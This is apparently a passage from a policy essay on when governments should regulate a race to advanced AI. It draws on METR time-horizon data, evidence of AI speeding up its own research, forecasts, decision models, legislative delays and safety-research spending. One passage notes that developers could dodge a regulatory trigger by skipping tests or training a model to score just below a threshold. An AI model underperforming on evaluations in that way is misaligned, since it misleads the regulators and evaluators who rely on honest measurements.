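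With a speed advantage of 1.05, the dilemma zone would begin at a setback risk of about 0.05, compared with 0.33 in the main example. A race with a risk of 0.2 would therefore need regulating if the advantage were 1.05, but not in the main example. The true advantage is probably larger than 1.05, because precautions also take up staff time and delay releases, but nobody has published an estimate of how much larger.

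The setback risk is even harder to estimate because the worst disasters have not happened, so there is no data on how often they occur. *Both eyes open* (2023), which extends the race model to private regulators, describes two of its parameters as highly uncertain. It also mentions a disagreement about whether AI safety is separate from AI capabilities. If they are not separate, the speed gained by skipping safety has no single value to measure.

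### Time horizons

Regulators who cannot measure the danger directly can track what AI systems are able to do. The best-known indicator is the time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times human experts on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI agent would succeed half the time. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR could not determine how far above 16 hours it was, because the tasks did not give reliable results beyond that level.

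METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities useful for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly on tasks with answers a computer can check, but did worse on tasks that needed judgement. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

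Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider their plans when AI can complete multi-week software projects without help. Two weeks of work is 80 hours, five times the 16-hour ceiling of the old tests. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, models would reach 80 hours about nine months after reaching 16, and a regulator using the old tests could not detect this.

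The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, a rule triggered by a particular horizon could therefore take effect almost five months too early or too late. The reanalysis could not check whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might distort the trend.

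The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can reflect different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

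Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the tests greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, which is messier. At OpenAI, the length of task that models completed with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest. Naam has little data from Anthropic, which has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His objection is stronger for the automation of research, where much depends on judgement, than for cyberattacks. An attacker can easily check whether a break-in has worked, so test results may be a good guide to that danger.

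### How much AI speeds up its own development

Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development would give a regulator reason to act sooner, because less time would remain before the next dangerous capability emerged. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. These figures came from ratings by Anthropic's own models. As of September, the company had not found a sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

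METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its conclusions on 5 November. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but considered that share very uncertain.

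The estimate depends on which models one counts. Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A regulator that looked only at public products would have underestimated the acceleration, which is another reason to track capabilities instead of releases.

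METR's evidence has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of the material that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The scores come from tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Allowing for these doubts, METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3. Because that range includes 2, a law set to take effect when progress doubled would have led to a dispute over whether it had doubled yet.

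A similar argument has begun over Anthropic's own safety policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have crossed it already. Sarma and colleagues propose a different threshold, which is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 26 per cent is about half that threshold, but leading a piece of research under supervision may not count as automating it.

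### Expert forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will match people differ by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines to outperform people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Prediction markets and models based on computing power mostly give dates in the 2030s, and some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI by 2029.

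Some of this spread comes from different definitions. Asking the question differently in a survey can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not arrived, and a study of 95 older predictions found no clear difference between those of experts and non-experts.

The forecasts differ too much to show whether the race to AGI will be short or long. Sarma and colleagues recommend using them to choose scenarios to prepare for, as military planners prepare for a war they consider unlikely. For security measures, they recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous model would be much worse than building the means to test for it too soon.

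### A decision under uncertainty

A regulator does not need to know the exact risk to make a reasonable choice. The following illustration uses the short race from the earlier sections, in which safe developers each get 51 per round. At a setback risk of 0.6, enforcing safety raises each developer's payoff by 20.4. At a risk of 0.2, it lowers the payoff by 10.2. If *q* is the probability that the risk is 0.6 and not 0.2, enforcement pays when

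*20.4q > 10.2(1 − q)*, which simplifies to *q > 1/3*

A regulator that thought the two risks equally likely should act, even though it might well be making developers worse off.

Harm to the public and the cost of enforcement both change this figure. Let *D* be the loss that one unsafe developer's disaster causes outsiders, and *k* the cost of enforcement, both per developer and per round. Enforcement then pays when

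*q > (10.2 + k − 0.2D) / (30.6 + 0.4D)*

| External harm *D* | Enforcement cost *k* | Enforcement pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 25.5 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 0 | 5.1 | 50% |
| 25.5 | 5.1 | 25% |
| 51 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 20.4 | 100%, so never |

Enforcement that costs nothing is justified at any risk of a setback if the external harm is at least equal to a safe developer's earnings. In the earlier example, where the harm was 3.5 times those earnings, enforcement is worthwhile at either level of risk as long as it costs no more than 25.5. For technologies that could seriously harm the public, the regulator's estimate of that harm may therefore matter more than its estimate of the setback risk.

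The regulator could also wait for better evidence. Suppose that the two risks are equally likely, that the regulator will learn the true one halfway through the race, and that gains and losses build up evenly. Ignoring external harm and enforcement costs, the expected gain per developer is:

| Policy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Enforce safety now and never lift the rule | 5.1 |
| Wait, then enforce safety if the risk is high | 5.1 |
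| Enforce safety now, then lift the rule if the risk is low | 7.7 |

The temporary rule is better than waiting whenever *q* is above one third, however long it takes to learn the risk. Because the rule can be lifted, acting too early does much less harm, while a disaster during the wait might be irreversible.

This result assumes that the regulator learns just as quickly with the rule in place. If people discover an AI system's dangers mainly by using it, strict limits would also delay the evidence. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies a company that learns both from scaling up its technology and from the passage of time, and whose interests differ from society's. In this setting, limits on how fast the company can scale up give the best guarantee against the worst case, even if the regulator does not know how the company learns or what it wants. Such limits also allow some use to continue,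 so learning does not stop.

### How long laws take

A rule cannot affect a race until it is in force. The last column of this table shows how much longer the tasks that AI can handle would become during the delay if horizons doubled every four months:

| Law | Final approval | Start | Delay | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | 1.7 times |
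| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | 8 times |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | May 2024 | August 2025 | 14 months | 11 times |
| EU AI Act, enforcement of those duties | May 2024 | August 2026 | 26 months | 90 times |

The table applies the same growth rate to every period, and a task eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. The table also leaves out the time it took to write the laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than four years before the duties for general-purpose models began. The original draft had no specific rules for such models, and legislators added them during negotiations.

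Long delays force a government to act on weaker evidence. Suppose it wants a rule in force before AI can do a month of human work (160 hours). If passing and applying the rule takes a year, the process has to begin when the horizon is 20 hours. If the measured horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3, the process has to begin at about 9 hours, a level that models had already passed by spring 2026.

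If legislators had approved the rule beforehand and it could take effect a month after being triggered, the trigger could be set at about 135 hours, or 60 hours with the same allowance for error. Preparing a rule in advance therefore lets a government wait for much better evidence without acting any later.

### Triggers, expiry dates and review

Sarma and colleagues are wary of triggers that would impose restrictions automatically, and would instead use indicators to organise regular reviews. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people argue about its significance once a model crosses it. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests expected to stay difficult for years, without any dramatic change in policy.

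Reviews alone also have a weakness, because officials can always decide to wait for the next one. A government could combine reviews with thresholds, so that crossing a threshold starts a temporary limit of, say, 90 days. Officials would have to decide within that time whether to extend the limit, and it would expire if they did nothing. This is close to the temporary rule in the example above, and it would keep a false alarm from becoming permanent over-regulation.

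An expiry date could weaken the limit. Developers facing a 90-day limit might prepare their next model and wait, and officials might let a useful rule lapse because they were busy or under pressure from companies. If the danger were very large, it would be safer for the limit to continue until officials decided to lift it. By contrast, the American AI Security Act, now before Congress, would let a developer release its model if the government missed its deadline.

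Companies could also try to avoid a trigger by not running the relevant test or by training a model to score just below the threshold. Using several indicators would make this harder, as would giving outside evaluators access to internal models. Reviews also have to be frequent. At the current rate of doubling, a government that checked once a year would find models handling tasks eight times as long as at the previous check. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if major advances come in the late 2020s.

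### When to pay for safety research

Safety research also has a best time, which may come before the danger is obvious. Gan's paper on computing power applies the illustrative takeoff scenario from Gan's work on competing companies to a single company that starts with the same split of computing power among capability research, safety research and customers.

Suppose that customers give up some of their share to pay for more safety research, while capability research continues at full speed. The last three policies below all cost customers the same, equal to about two months of service during the takeoff:

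| Safety's share of computing power | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51% |

Spending early is better because knowledge reduces only the dangers that come after it is gained. Computing power is also less valuable to customers early on, when the company has less of it and its models are weaker. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the best of these policies reduces it to 14 per cent.

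Spending early would lose its advantage if safety research became more productive fast enough as models improved. In Gan's scenario, its productivity would have to more than triple over the takeoff, and possibly rise much more. Amodei argues that researchers can learn much more from current models than from those of 2023, which supports spending more on safety research soon.

Gan finds that the extra computing power should come from capability research as well as customers if the computing power that research frees at the end of the takeoff could not all go to customers. In the main example, the dividing line is a customer share of 63.5 per cent after the takeoff. The answer depends on how much a company already spends on research. At least 73 per cent of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, which favours slowing capability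 research in Gan's model.

A regulator would have to set the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan tests this with 13 versions of the technology and rules that keep the shares constant. In the ten versions where safety research does not also improve capabilities, committing in advance raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with the best constant rule tested for that version. Where safety research does improve capabilities, the increase can be as much as 5.9 points in the main case where all the freed computing power can go to customers. The regulator could eliminate that increase by finding out in advance whether safety research improves capabilities, but learning whether it is unproductive would not help.
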